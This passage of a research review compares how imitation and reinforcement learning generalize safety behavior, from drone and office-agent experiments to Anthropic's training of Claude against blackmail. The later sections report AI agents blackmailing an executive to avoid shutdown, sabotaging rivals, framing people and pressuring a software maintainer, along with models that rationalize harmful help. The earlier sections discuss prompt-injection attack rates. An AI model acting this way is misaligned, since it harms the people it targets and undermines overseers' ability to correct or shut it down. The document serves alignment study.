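The proof assumes that disturbances die out quickly enough, that the system splits into separate one-dimensional problems like the drone's, and that the direction α describes meets a minor technical condition. Even when these assumptions hold, the multiplier can be less than 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. With the values the researchers used in one set of simulations, the multiplier exceeds 1 only if ‖*A*‖ is below about 0.24. However, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe teacher,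 including in random systems that broke the assumptions.

The theorem is about steepness, and Slutzky and colleagues rely on other research to link steepness to difficulty in learning. The theorem also compares only the best safe controller with the best unsafe one. A cruder safe policy can be very simple, since "land immediately" is the same for every destination. The difficulty arises when the learner has to be both safe and good at the task.

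### Three experiments with safe and unsafe teachers

The researchers trained students to copy each kind of teacher in three settings. For linear control and the drone, the table gives the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's, as a percentage of the teacher's squared output. For customer records, it gives the percentage of the student's actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's.

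| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, copying whole controllers | Safe | 0.01 | 12.7 |
| | Unsafe | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Linear control, copying single actions | Safe | 0.02 | 40.2 |
| | Unsafe | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Drone | Safe, avoids forbidden regions | 0.006 | 1.4 |
| | Safe, handles pushes | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| | Unsafe | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
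| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The linear systems had ten dimensions. In one version, the student received the teacher's complete controller for 64,000 tasks, so its errors can't be due to too few demonstrations per task. The student copied the safe teacher more closely than the unsafe one on those tasks, but on new tasks it did about 90 times worse at copying the safe teacher than the unsafe one.

The drone, a simulated 27-gram quadcopter, had two seconds to fly to a target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another coped with pushes of up to a fifth of the drone's weight. The researchers trained the first by penalizing it for entering a cube, and raised the penalty in stages from 0 to 2,000 points. Knox and colleagues suggested something similar for driving rewards. The students, which were smaller neural networks, copied flights to 30 targets and then faced 10 new ones. On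 the new targets, students of the safe teachers made errors six to eight times as large as students of the unsafe teacher did.

A tiny error in rotor speed could take the drone into a cube, while a larger one in open air might be harmless, so these errors don't measure how often the drone would crash. The student also received only the drone's state and the target's position, so it could learn where the cubes were only from how the teacher flew around them. If a cube stood on the way to a new target and no demonstration had passed near it, the student had no information about it.

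In the customer-records experiment, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which created and updated records in an office program through a web browser. The safe version had seven safety rules in its instructions. For example, it had to notify the user before saving personal information, and warn the user before entering a phone number that didn't have exactly ten digits or a due date that was earlier than the start date. The student, a small language model from Meta called Llama 3.2 1B, trained on demonstrations of 24 kinds of task, and the researchers tested it on 6 others. It never saw the rules, so it had to infer them from the teacher's behavior.

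The safe demonstrations contained 2,673 actions and the unsafe ones 2,349. If the 324 extra actions (12 percent of the safe total) were all warnings, and the student did the other steps equally well with both teachers, then it got roughly a fifth of the warnings wrong on familiar tasks and roughly nine tenths wrong on new ones. Some of those errors may be harmless, because the scoring required an exact match and counted a correct warning in different words as a mistake.

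Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough. They suggest finding representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them. For example, a drone that received its distance to the nearest forbidden region might be able to use the same avoidance rule on every route. The researchers did not test such a remedy, nor did they try giving the office student the written rules, which were all that GPT-5.2 needed.

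Other experiments suggest that safety carries over better when the right response changes little between tasks. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes a defense against attacks on AI agents, set up using only 55 tasks with a file-system tool. It was then tested in eight unfamiliar domains, including databases and online shopping, where the tools were new but the danger was still an attack on the agent. The defense cut the share of successful attacks in these domains from 41–63 percent to 0–7 percent, depending on the model.

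### Training with rewards instead

The experiments with safe teachers tested only imitation. On robot arms, RL retained more of its success than imitation did when objects or starting positions changed, but that test measured ability rather than safety. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used simulated diabetes patients to test whether safety learned through RL carries over to new patients. They trained each policy, which recommended insulin and meals, on one patient under a safety constraint, then tested it on nine others.

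Seven of the eight RL methods kept the training patient's blood sugar in the healthy range for 83 to 89 percent of the time, but for only 74 to 78 percent with new patients. The eighth did badly with both. RL with safety constraints can therefore have a similar problem, although training on one patient is a severe test. The measure combines safety with success at the task, so the experiment can't show which of the two carried over less well.

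Checking each recommendation in advance recovered much of the loss. Kwon and colleagues added a model that predicted blood sugar up to two hours ahead from a patient's recent history, and used it to steer the policy away from recommendations that looked dangerous. For some methods, this increased time in the healthy range by about 14 percentage points. A shield made of fixed rules often made things worse. It gave a large insulin correction, which pushed blood sugar too low, and then recommended food, which pushed it up again.

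In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for language models. They trained agents to plan, check the plan for safety if necessary, and then act or refuse. The reward came mainly from an AI judge that compared pairs of attempts at the same task. On unfamiliar benchmarks, one model's score for carrying out harmful tasks fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Another completed 85 percent of harmless tasks on a security benchmark, up from 44 percent. A third model, which had been overcautious, became more useful but somewhat less safe. These results compare the models with themselves before training, so they don't show whether RL did better than imitation would have.

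### SFT, RL and both together

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, makes that comparison on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. The researchers built AgentDoG, a model that classifies whether an agent's whole sequence of actions was safe. For SFT, they used it to select 28,705 safe demonstrations and added 50,000 of ordinary tool use. For RL, they used it to score safety on 15,222 simulated tasks. The table gives results in percent.

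| Measure | Original model | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (AgentHarm) | 28 | 75 | 59 | 77 |
| Safe behavior with tools (AgentSafetyBench) | 34 | 53 | 46 | 59 |
| Attacks that succeeded (AgentSecurityBench) | 90 | 24 | 65 | 47 |
| Ordinary tasks completed (AgentDojo) | 77 | 43 | 81 | 53 |
| Ordinary tasks completed (AgentDyn) | 49 | 6 | 19 | 23 |
| Correct function calls (BFCL) | 76 | 81 | 68 | 81 |

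SFT improved safety more than RL did on all three safety measures, but it greatly reduced usefulness on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. RL preserved usefulness on AgentDojo but not on AgentDyn or in function calls. Using both gave the best results on two of the safety measures and recovered some of the lost usefulness, but it made the model more vulnerable to attacks than SFT alone did. The researchers saved the RL model every 50 steps and reported the best version, which may slightly favor RL.

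The reward may partly explain why RL defended less well against attacks. On some tasks, an attacker had planted instructions in the agent's environment, and the reward was

0.5*U* + 0.25*S* + 0.25*US*,

where *U* measures success at the user's task and *S* measures safety, both from 0 to 1. An agent that finishes the task but also obeys the attacker gets 0.5 points. One that resists the attacker but fails the task gets only 0.25. The reward therefore ranks an unsafe success above a safe failure, much as most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined ranked a crash above staying parked. An agent that does both things right still gets the most, at 1 point.

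The ordinary demonstrations also made the model less useful. Training on them alone lowered its AgentDojo score from 77 to 36 percent, and adding the safety demonstrations raised it to 43. On AgentDyn, the ordinary demonstrations lowered the score from 49 to 25 percent, and adding the safety demonstrations lowered it further, to 6.

The measured loss of usefulness also depends on the test. AgentAlign's developers had reported little loss from their safety SFT method, but *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) examined a similar model trained with it, using harder tests that checked whether every step had worked. On these tests, the model's success at multi-turn function calls fell from 64 to 17 percent after the training.

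What the demonstrations show also matters. For agents that operate a computer, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) compares demonstrations of refusing with demonstrations of handling a risk and carrying on. An agent trained only on ordinary tasks succeeded at 49.0 percent of tasks on a standard benchmark and avoided 6.7 percent of attacks. Adding risk-handling demonstrations raised these figures to 53.2 and 13.0 percent. Adding refusals as well raised attack avoidance to 66.3 percent, so refusals provided most of the protection. The agent still succeeded at 49.7 percent of ordinary tasks, about the same as without any safety demonstrations.

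### How many safety requirements to test

If success on one task is weak evidence of safety on the next, a developer needs to know how many tasks to check. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who also worked on the 2016 argument that accident penalties are too noisy to learn from, treat this as a sampling problem in *Alignment via Generalization* (2026). They describe the intended behavior as a large collection of requirements, each with its own situations, measure of error and maximum acceptable error. One requirement might be to imitate human drivers on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in hazardous scenes. Imitating humans better than the first requires can't make up for failing the second.

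To check a finished model, the developer draws new requirements at random and tests the model on several examples of each. If the model passes them all, the developer can be confident, at level 1 − δ, that it seriously violates no more than a share ε of all requirements, provided that the number drawn was at least

2 ln(1/δ) / ε.

For 95 percent confidence and a share of 1 percent, this comes to 600 requirements. If a serious violation means exceeding the limit by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, each requirement needs 35 examples, or 21,000 in total. The 3/*n* rule for clean trials would give about 300 requirements, but the number doubles here because 35 examples are guaranteed to expose a violation only about half the time.

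By this standard, the six new office tasks were enough to show a large difference between teachers but far too few to show that a student is safe. A student that passed a perfect safety check on all six could still fail on as many as 39 percent of such tasks, at 95 percent confidence.

The number of requirements a model needs in training is still unknown. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also propose a form of oversampling that gives more weight in each round to the requirements the model still fails. They prove that, under their assumptions, the model eventually satisfies all the training requirements, but the proof doesn't extend to new ones. The figure of 600 also applies only to dangers someone has included in the collection.

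Nobody has yet trained one student by imitation and another by RL on the same safe tasks, then compared them on the same new tasks. The office student had about 1 billion parameters and the model in the AgentDoG experiments had 4 billion, so much larger models might infer the purpose of a warning from fewer examples. The office demonstrations contained only actions, so it is also unknown whether a student would do better if the teacher gave its reasons.

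The drone was given new targets and the office agents new tasks, but the forbidden cubes and the seven safety rules stayed the same, so these were new combinations of familiar elements. The diabetes patients differed from the training patient in how their bodies responded to insulin and food. The agent benchmarks changed the tools and tasks but used known types of harmful request and attack. None of these tests isolated a new kind of event.

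## Language models under changed rules: does reinforcement learning generalize better?

The office agent in the last section had to infer seven safety rules from its teacher's behavior. A language model can also read a rule in its instructions, but it may not follow a new rule after training under an old one. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a card game and a navigation task. Further RL training made the model better at following changed rules, while further SFT made it worse. The title became a slogan, and robotics researchers later looked for the same pattern in robot arms. Newer experiments suggest that much of the difference came from the demonstrations used for SFT.

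### A card game with a changed rule

In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to write an equation that uses each card's number once and equals 24. Under the rules in its instructions, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

Suppose a hand has an ace (1), a 3, a 6 and a king. If the king counts as 10, one way to make 24 is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1. If the king counts as 13, that formula gives 33, so the model needs another, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3. A model that reads the rule and does the arithmetic can find a formula that works, but one that has learned to treat every king as 10 will give the old formula.

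In the navigation task, the model followed written directions along streets in New York. It trained with compass commands such as "north" and "southwest", then was tested with commands such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks came in a text version and a version with images.

The model was Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. After initial SFT, one copy continued with SFT on correct answers and another with RL, using the same amount of computation. In the card game, RL gave 5 points for a correct equation and between −1 and −3 for various mistakes. The model had up to five attempts at each hand, with feedback after each one.

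The results in the table are percentages. For the changed navigation commands, they show the share of individual steps that were correct. The last two rows come from separate tests that changed the images but not the rules.

| Change after training | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation commands, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
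| Navigation commands, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Other cities instead of New York | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The harm from SFT is clearer than the benefit from RL. In text navigation, further SFT reduced accuracy from 81 to 1 percent, even though the instructions listed the new commands. RL raised the success rate in the card game by only 3 or 4 percentage points, and the model still failed about 85 percent of hands. With images and new commands, models trained with either method completed no more than 1 percent of whole routes. The large gain in other cities comes from a test of only 18 routes, of which the model completed 14 (77.8 percent).

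"RL" here also means RL after SFT. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the original Llama model, every run failed because the model wrote long, unstructured answers that earned no useful reward. RL also couldn't fix a model that had already had too much SFT. The experiment therefore supports moderate SFT followed by RL, but provides little evidence for RL alone.

Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and feedback. The model still got worse under the new rule, and they concluded that SFT itself, rather than the data, was the cause. Other researchers have since challenged that conclusion.

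### Varying the instructions

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game with two other models and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and were tested with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols instead. After ordinary SFT, success with the new commands was zero.

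To find out why, the researchers built a test whose instructions asked for numbers but whose scoring accepted only the old words. A model from Alibaba's Qwen family succeeded 93 percent of the time, almost as often as under the training rule (98 percent). It could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions. The instructions had been the same throughout training, so the model could do well without using them.

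To fix this, Lin and colleagues used four random words as commands in each Sokoban example and explained what they meant, and they used several different values for face cards in the card examples. They also tried demonstrations that included worked reasoning instead of only the answer. The table shows the percentage of card hands that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved.

| Training | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
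|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT, varied instructions | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT, both | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RL | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Varied instructions taught the model to read the rule, but it still couldn't do the arithmetic when the rule produced numbers above 10. Adding worked reasoning largely solved this, and SFT with both changes beat RL on every test except five-card hands. On those, RL led by 14 points, although with the Qwen model SFT led by 29 percent to 22.

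This result still involved RL, because the worked reasoning came from another model that the researchers had first trained by RL on the same tasks. They kept only its correct solutions. The experiment shows that a model can learn to handle new rules by copying good reasoning, if someone can supply enough of it.

### Training longer on better demonstrations

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether SFT on math problems also makes a model better at coding and science. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on about 20,000 problems, each with a long worked solution from a larger model. After one pass through the data, math scores rose substantially, but many other scores fell or barely improved, as in earlier studies.

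Over eight passes, several of these scores dipped and then rose above their starting level. The coding score rose from 37.5 to 55.1 percent and the science score from 44.1 to 63.3 percent. Someone who stopped after the first pass would have concluded that SFT did not generalize.

Longer training did not make up for poor demonstrations. Training on the same problems with short human-written solutions of mixed quality lowered the coding score to 20.4 percent. Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game, much like the card game, raised it to 43.8 percent. The game involves no programming, so the model probably learned general habits such as checking a result and backing up after a dead end. Model size also mattered. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test.

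Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same problems for the same number of updates, and SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and RL depends heavily on the reward.

As a serious side effect, this training made the models more willing to help with harmful requests, although the demonstrations contained only math. Before training, they often refused briefly. Afterward, they tended to start with a warning, reason toward an excuse such as "for educational purposes", and then give the harmful details. A keyword search found such rationalizing in 67 percent of responses, up from 6 percent before training. After training on the same solutions without the long reasoning, the figure was 31 percent. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to persist through obstacles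 and treated their own refusals as another obstacle. If so, the models became less safe because the skill generalized well.

### Matching the data that RL uses

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noted that comparisons of RL and SFT often give RL more data. They used RL to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on math, with eight attempts at each problem, whereas SFT would normally use one correct solution. The model's average score on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning rose from 33.8 to 43.8.

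| Source of the SFT solutions | One per problem | As many as RL used |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The larger datasets had about 138,000 solutions, about 98,000 of which ended in a wrong answer. Including the wrong ones helped, perhaps because many of their steps were correct.

With equal data, SFT on the best mixture did about as well as RL. It scored 0.6 points higher, but that difference is close to the margin of error, and each result comes from a single training run. However, 90 percent of the mixture came from the model already trained with RL. SFT on solutions from the stronger model alone scored 7 points below RL. SFT could therefore reproduce the benefits of RL by copying the RL-trained model's output, but demonstrations from an independent expert were not enough to match it.

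Part of that gap may reflect how the models formatted their answers. One of the twelve tests, MMLU-Pro, has ten options per question, so guessing would score about 10 percent. After SFT on one solution per problem from the stronger model, the score was 1.1 percent, compared with 45.7 percent after RL. A score that far below chance suggests that the grading software often couldn't find an answer in the expected format.

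Larger datasets also contained more variety, and a few unusual demonstrations can be valuable. Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the methods in each solution and found 138, from parity arguments to generating functions. Models trained on more solutions used the rare methods more often in other subjects and solved more questions with them. When the researchers left out solutions with rare methods, the number of MMLU-Pro questions the model solved with such methods fell from 108 to 40.

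RL also selects its data by difficulty. GRPO, the RL method in most of these comparisons, scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, so it learns mostly from problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage to this selection and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT data.

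### SFT as RL with an unusual reward

The two methods also differ in how strongly they respond to unlikely answers. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to a certain question. SFT changes the model in the direction that most increases the log probability of the demonstrated answer *y*\*:

∇ log π(*y*\*).

RL draws answers from the model itself and weights each one by its reward *r*(*y*). Its average update is

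Σ π(*y*) · *r*(*y*) · ∇ log π(*y*),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, showed that the SFT update has the same form. Suppose the reward is 1/π(*y*) for the demonstrated answer and zero for every other answer. All the other terms disappear, leaving

π(*y*\*) · [1 / π(*y*\*)] · ∇ log π(*y*\*) = ∇ log π(*y*\*),

which is the SFT update. SFT is therefore equivalent to RL with a reward for exactly copying the demonstration, and that reward grows as the demonstration becomes less likely under the model. If the model would give the demonstrated answer half the time, the reward is 2. If it would do so once in a thousand times, the reward is 1,000.

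Suppose a model scores each possible answer and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula. If the demonstrated answer has probability *p*, SFT pushes its score up with a strength of 1 − *p*. RL with a reward of 1 for that answer pushes it up with an average strength of *p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.5, the strengths are 0.5 for SFT and 0.25 for RL. At *p* = 0.001, they are 0.999 and about 0.001. Unlikely demonstrations therefore have the most effect in SFT and almost none in RL.

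Wu and colleagues believe that this extra weight makes SFT overfit to unusual demonstrations. They cancel it by multiplying the training signal for each token (roughly, a word) by the model's current probability for that token. For one Qwen math model with 7 billion parameters, ordinary SFT raised the average score on five math tests from 21.3 to 23.6 percent, while the modified version raised it to 37.2 percent. The demonstrations came from NuminaMath. A later version of that collection supplied the mixed-quality solutions that lowered scores in Ren and colleagues' experiment, so some of the gain may come from learning less from bad demonstrations. Lin and colleagues' results show that ordinary SFT can generalize despite the weighting.

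For a rare danger, the extra weight may be what is needed. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of responding correctly, a demonstration pushes it strongly toward the right response. RL can reinforce that response only after the model produces it by chance, and the probability of that happening at least once in eight attempts is 0.8 percent. The modified version of SFT would give such a demonstration very little weight.

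### Why RL forgets less

Training a model strongly toward unfamiliar answers can damage skills it already has. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, and trained the robot-arm model OpenVLA to pick up a can. When supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did equally well on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities.

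The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. The researchers measured this with KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. This divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 percent in language models.

The image task shows why RL changes the model less than SFT. The model sees a handwritten digit and is correct if it names any digit of the same parity (even or odd). For example, shown a 4, it might start with a 60 percent probability of answering "4", 20 percent for "8", and 20 percent for odd digits. The smallest change that makes it always correct is to drop the odd digits and keep the rest in proportion, giving 75 percent for "4" and 25 percent for "8". The KL divergence from the starting point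 is then log(1/0.8), or 0.22. If the demonstrations label every even digit "8", SFT pulls the model toward answering "8" every time, which is also always correct but has a divergence of log(1/0.2), or 1.61.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a yes/no reward ends at the correct policy closest to the starting policy. RL reinforces answers that the model already gives, so nothing pushes the model toward a more distant policy.

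They also tested whether penalties for wrong answers explain the difference. Training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved earlier skills about as well as full RL. A method that penalized wrong answers but used only examples from outside the model caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In the image task, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the labels were chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model. The source of the examples therefore mattered more than the penalties, which fits Hou and colleagues' success with solutions from the RL-trained model.

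Staying close to the original model is useful only if that model mostly behaves well. If it would respond wrongly to a rare danger, it has to change.

### From card games to rare dangers

These tests suit RL much better than most rare dangers do. A program can check an equation instantly, and the model can practice on thousands of card hands without hurting anyone. By contrast, the outcome of a single trip down a school street rarely shows whether the driving was safe.

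A rare danger also allows only one attempt. Chu and colleagues varied how many attempts the model had at each hand in the text version of the card game. RL improved success under the new card values by 6 points when the model had ten attempts, but by only half a point when it had one.

Demonstrations don't need an automatic check or repeated trials, but the remedies that help supervised fine-tuning generalize have limits too. Lin and colleagues varied the commands and card values because they knew the test would change them. For a real danger, someone would have to guess what might change. Worked reasoning is also easiest to collect where a program can discard wrong solutions, as it did in these experiments. The claim that reinforcement learning generalizes better is therefore a poor reason to choose penalties over demonstrations for rare dangers.

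None of the tests contained a new kind of event. The changed card values and commands recombined familiar elements. The model already knew the number 13 and the word "left", and the instructions stated the new rule. The math training did not include coding or science, but the models had learned a good deal about both before that training.

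## Teaching Claude not to blackmail

Worked reasoning helped language models apply a card-game skill under new rules. Anthropic, which develops Claude, found a similar effect when teaching Claude not to blackmail. In simulated office jobs, earlier versions of Claude sometimes blackmailed a person to avoid being shut down. Demonstrations of refusing to blackmail helped only a little, but demonstrations that also explained the refusal nearly ended the behavior.

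### The test

Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Agentic Misalignment*. A model works as a company's email agent and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Nobody asks the agent to act on either fact. It can accept the shutdown, object openly, or threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the plan. Other versions give the agent a chance to sabotage a rival AI's research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call this kind of staged temptation a honeypot.

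Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs of a fictional scenario. An ordinary email agent would very rarely find both a threat to itself and compromising material about the person behind the threat in the same inbox. But a single case could do serious harm, and something similar has happened outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that, after a software maintainer rejected its work, published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

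### Why the existing safety training missed it

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer of Anthropic's two accounts, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. Claude 4's safety training had relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from a reward based on people's ratings of its responses. Nearly all the prompts were ordinary chats, and almost none involved an agent using tools.

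The researchers concluded that the blackmail came from a gap in training rather than from training that had accidentally rewarded it. The model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, which includes many stories about AIs that resist being shut down. Two findings support this explanation. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a smaller model, misbehavior in the agent tests fell slightly and then leveled off. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behavior was partly tied to the Claude character.

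### Declining, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried training on the dangerous situation itself. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios that closely resembled the tests, collected the model's responses, and kept about 10,000 in which it resisted the temptation. SFT on these responses lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior across the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests only from 22 to 15 percent.

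The team then collected new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly within society's rules, and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers again kept only the responses in which the model declined, and removed the instruction before training. The misbehavior rate fell to about 3 percent. Anthropic's shorter post describes this step as rewriting the earlier responses, but the longer post says the model generated new ones.

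Both sets of demonstrations showed the same action but differed in what the model wrote about it. In an example without the instruction, the AI refuses to sabotage a competitor because that "would compromise my integrity", but it mostly writes about the competition between them. In an example with the instruction, it lists its obligations, recognizes that changing the data would be falsification, and plans to object through proper channels. The comparison is therefore between responses with a little reasoning and responses with a lot, and the instruction may also have changed which values the responses expressed. The researchers got similar results when they cut every dataset to 8,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the result.

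"Reasoning" here means the explanation the model gives in its response. The researchers had turned off the private reasoning that some models produce before they answer.

These results suggest that the office student that copied GPT-5.2's warnings did so badly on new tasks partly because its demonstrations contained actions without explanations. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) found a further problem with such demonstrations. Dixit trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of tool use, some including harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's program. In a scenario from the same family as the blackmail test, the model's rate of leaking confidential information rose from 4.6 to 24.9 percent. Training on the same records after another model had removed every harmful step still raised the rate to 24.6 percent. Training on records that were harmless from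 the start raised it to 15.5 percent.

Dixit tested one model with one version of the prompt, so the size of the effect may differ in other cases. But the result shows that demonstrations containing only acceptable actions can still make a model behave worse. Keeping only the responses in which Claude declined was the same type of filtering.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on near-copies of a test makes the test less useful, because a good score may mean only that the model has learned the test. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset with no blackmail and no threats to the AI, in which the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defenses should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, explains why the people responsible for the grid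 should decide, and suggests ways to respond faster without giving up oversight.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate tokens | Misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, declining | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, declining with more reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| Near-copies, declining with more reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

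The advice matched the largest set of near-copies with about one twenty-eighth as much text. To produce this advice, Claude first wrote a response under an instruction based on the company's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote the response to follow the relevant part of the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no added data. The advice format was therefore not enough by itself, and much of the benefit came from using a written standard to improve the demonstrations.

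The researchers also ran an automated assessment covering a wider range of misbehavior. Training on near-copies of the honeypots greatly reduced misbehavior on the honeypots but did not improve the results on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

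Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of good judgment, because it was also trained on near-copies of the test. Later models' scores are more informative, because Anthropic did not train them on that data.

### Constitution documents and stories

If the model had learned bad expectations about AI from text, more text might correct them. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents written by Claude, including blog posts, podcast transcripts and essays about the constitution. They also used stories in which an AI behaves well and the narration describes its reasons. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A short round of SFT on ordinary conversations then taught the models to chat.

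Training on a large set of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with the 22 and 3 percent above, because they cover only blackmail and come from models with less safety training. But the reduction was proportionally smaller than the one from a few million tokens of good advice, and it took far more text. One collection of more than 300 million tokens lowered the rate from over 60 to 25 percent, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added documents.

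The models recalled the constitution less accurately after training on questions and answers than after training on documents containing the same information. They still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not fully adopted the character in the documents.

### The same demonstrations, different values

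A demonstration usually fits more than one explanation, and documents can influence which one a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two copies of a small Llama model. One copy was trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to valuing affordable goods, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to loyalty to America. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

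The two copies learned different values from these conversations. When asked about art, transportation and fashion, the first copy preferred affordable items. The second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect. The documents seem to have supplied an explanation, and the cheese conversations taught the model to act on it.

Li and colleagues, all Anthropic staff or fellows, then applied the method to the email-agent tests. Their documents explained why an AI should not put its own survival first, and their demonstrations were single-turn conversations without tools. Training on the documents and then the demonstrations reduced the average misbehavior rate from 68 to 5 percent for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent for a newer one. Training only on demonstrations that included reasoning reduced the rates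 to 48 and 14 percent.

The advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. With up to 80,000 examples, the newer Qwen model reached almost zero when trained only on demonstrations with reasoning. Documents may therefore be most useful when good demonstrations are scarce, as they are for rare dangers.

The researchers also compared three versions of the written standard. One had only five rules, the second added explanations of those rules, and the third instead added more detailed rules, making it as long as the second. Both additions reduced misbehavior, but explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. In the older Qwen model, this happened in 20 percent of cases with the five rules alone, 12 percent with the extra rules, and 2 percent with the explanations.

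### How easily the effect disappears

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that values taught by documents can be fragile. They invented a world in which a model assigns trading crews to voyages, and wrote documents about a charter that determines which crew to choose. They then trained the model on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the two later differed, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

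The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones whose correct answer was the cheapest crew, even though the charter required a different one. The model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, despite training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter and related subjects. It still described and endorsed the charter as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

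Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the demonstrations. Documents about the charter raised compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 percent in a large model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. Both rates are still far too low for a rule that has to work the first time. The documents helped even less when they described the two rules without showing anyone following them.

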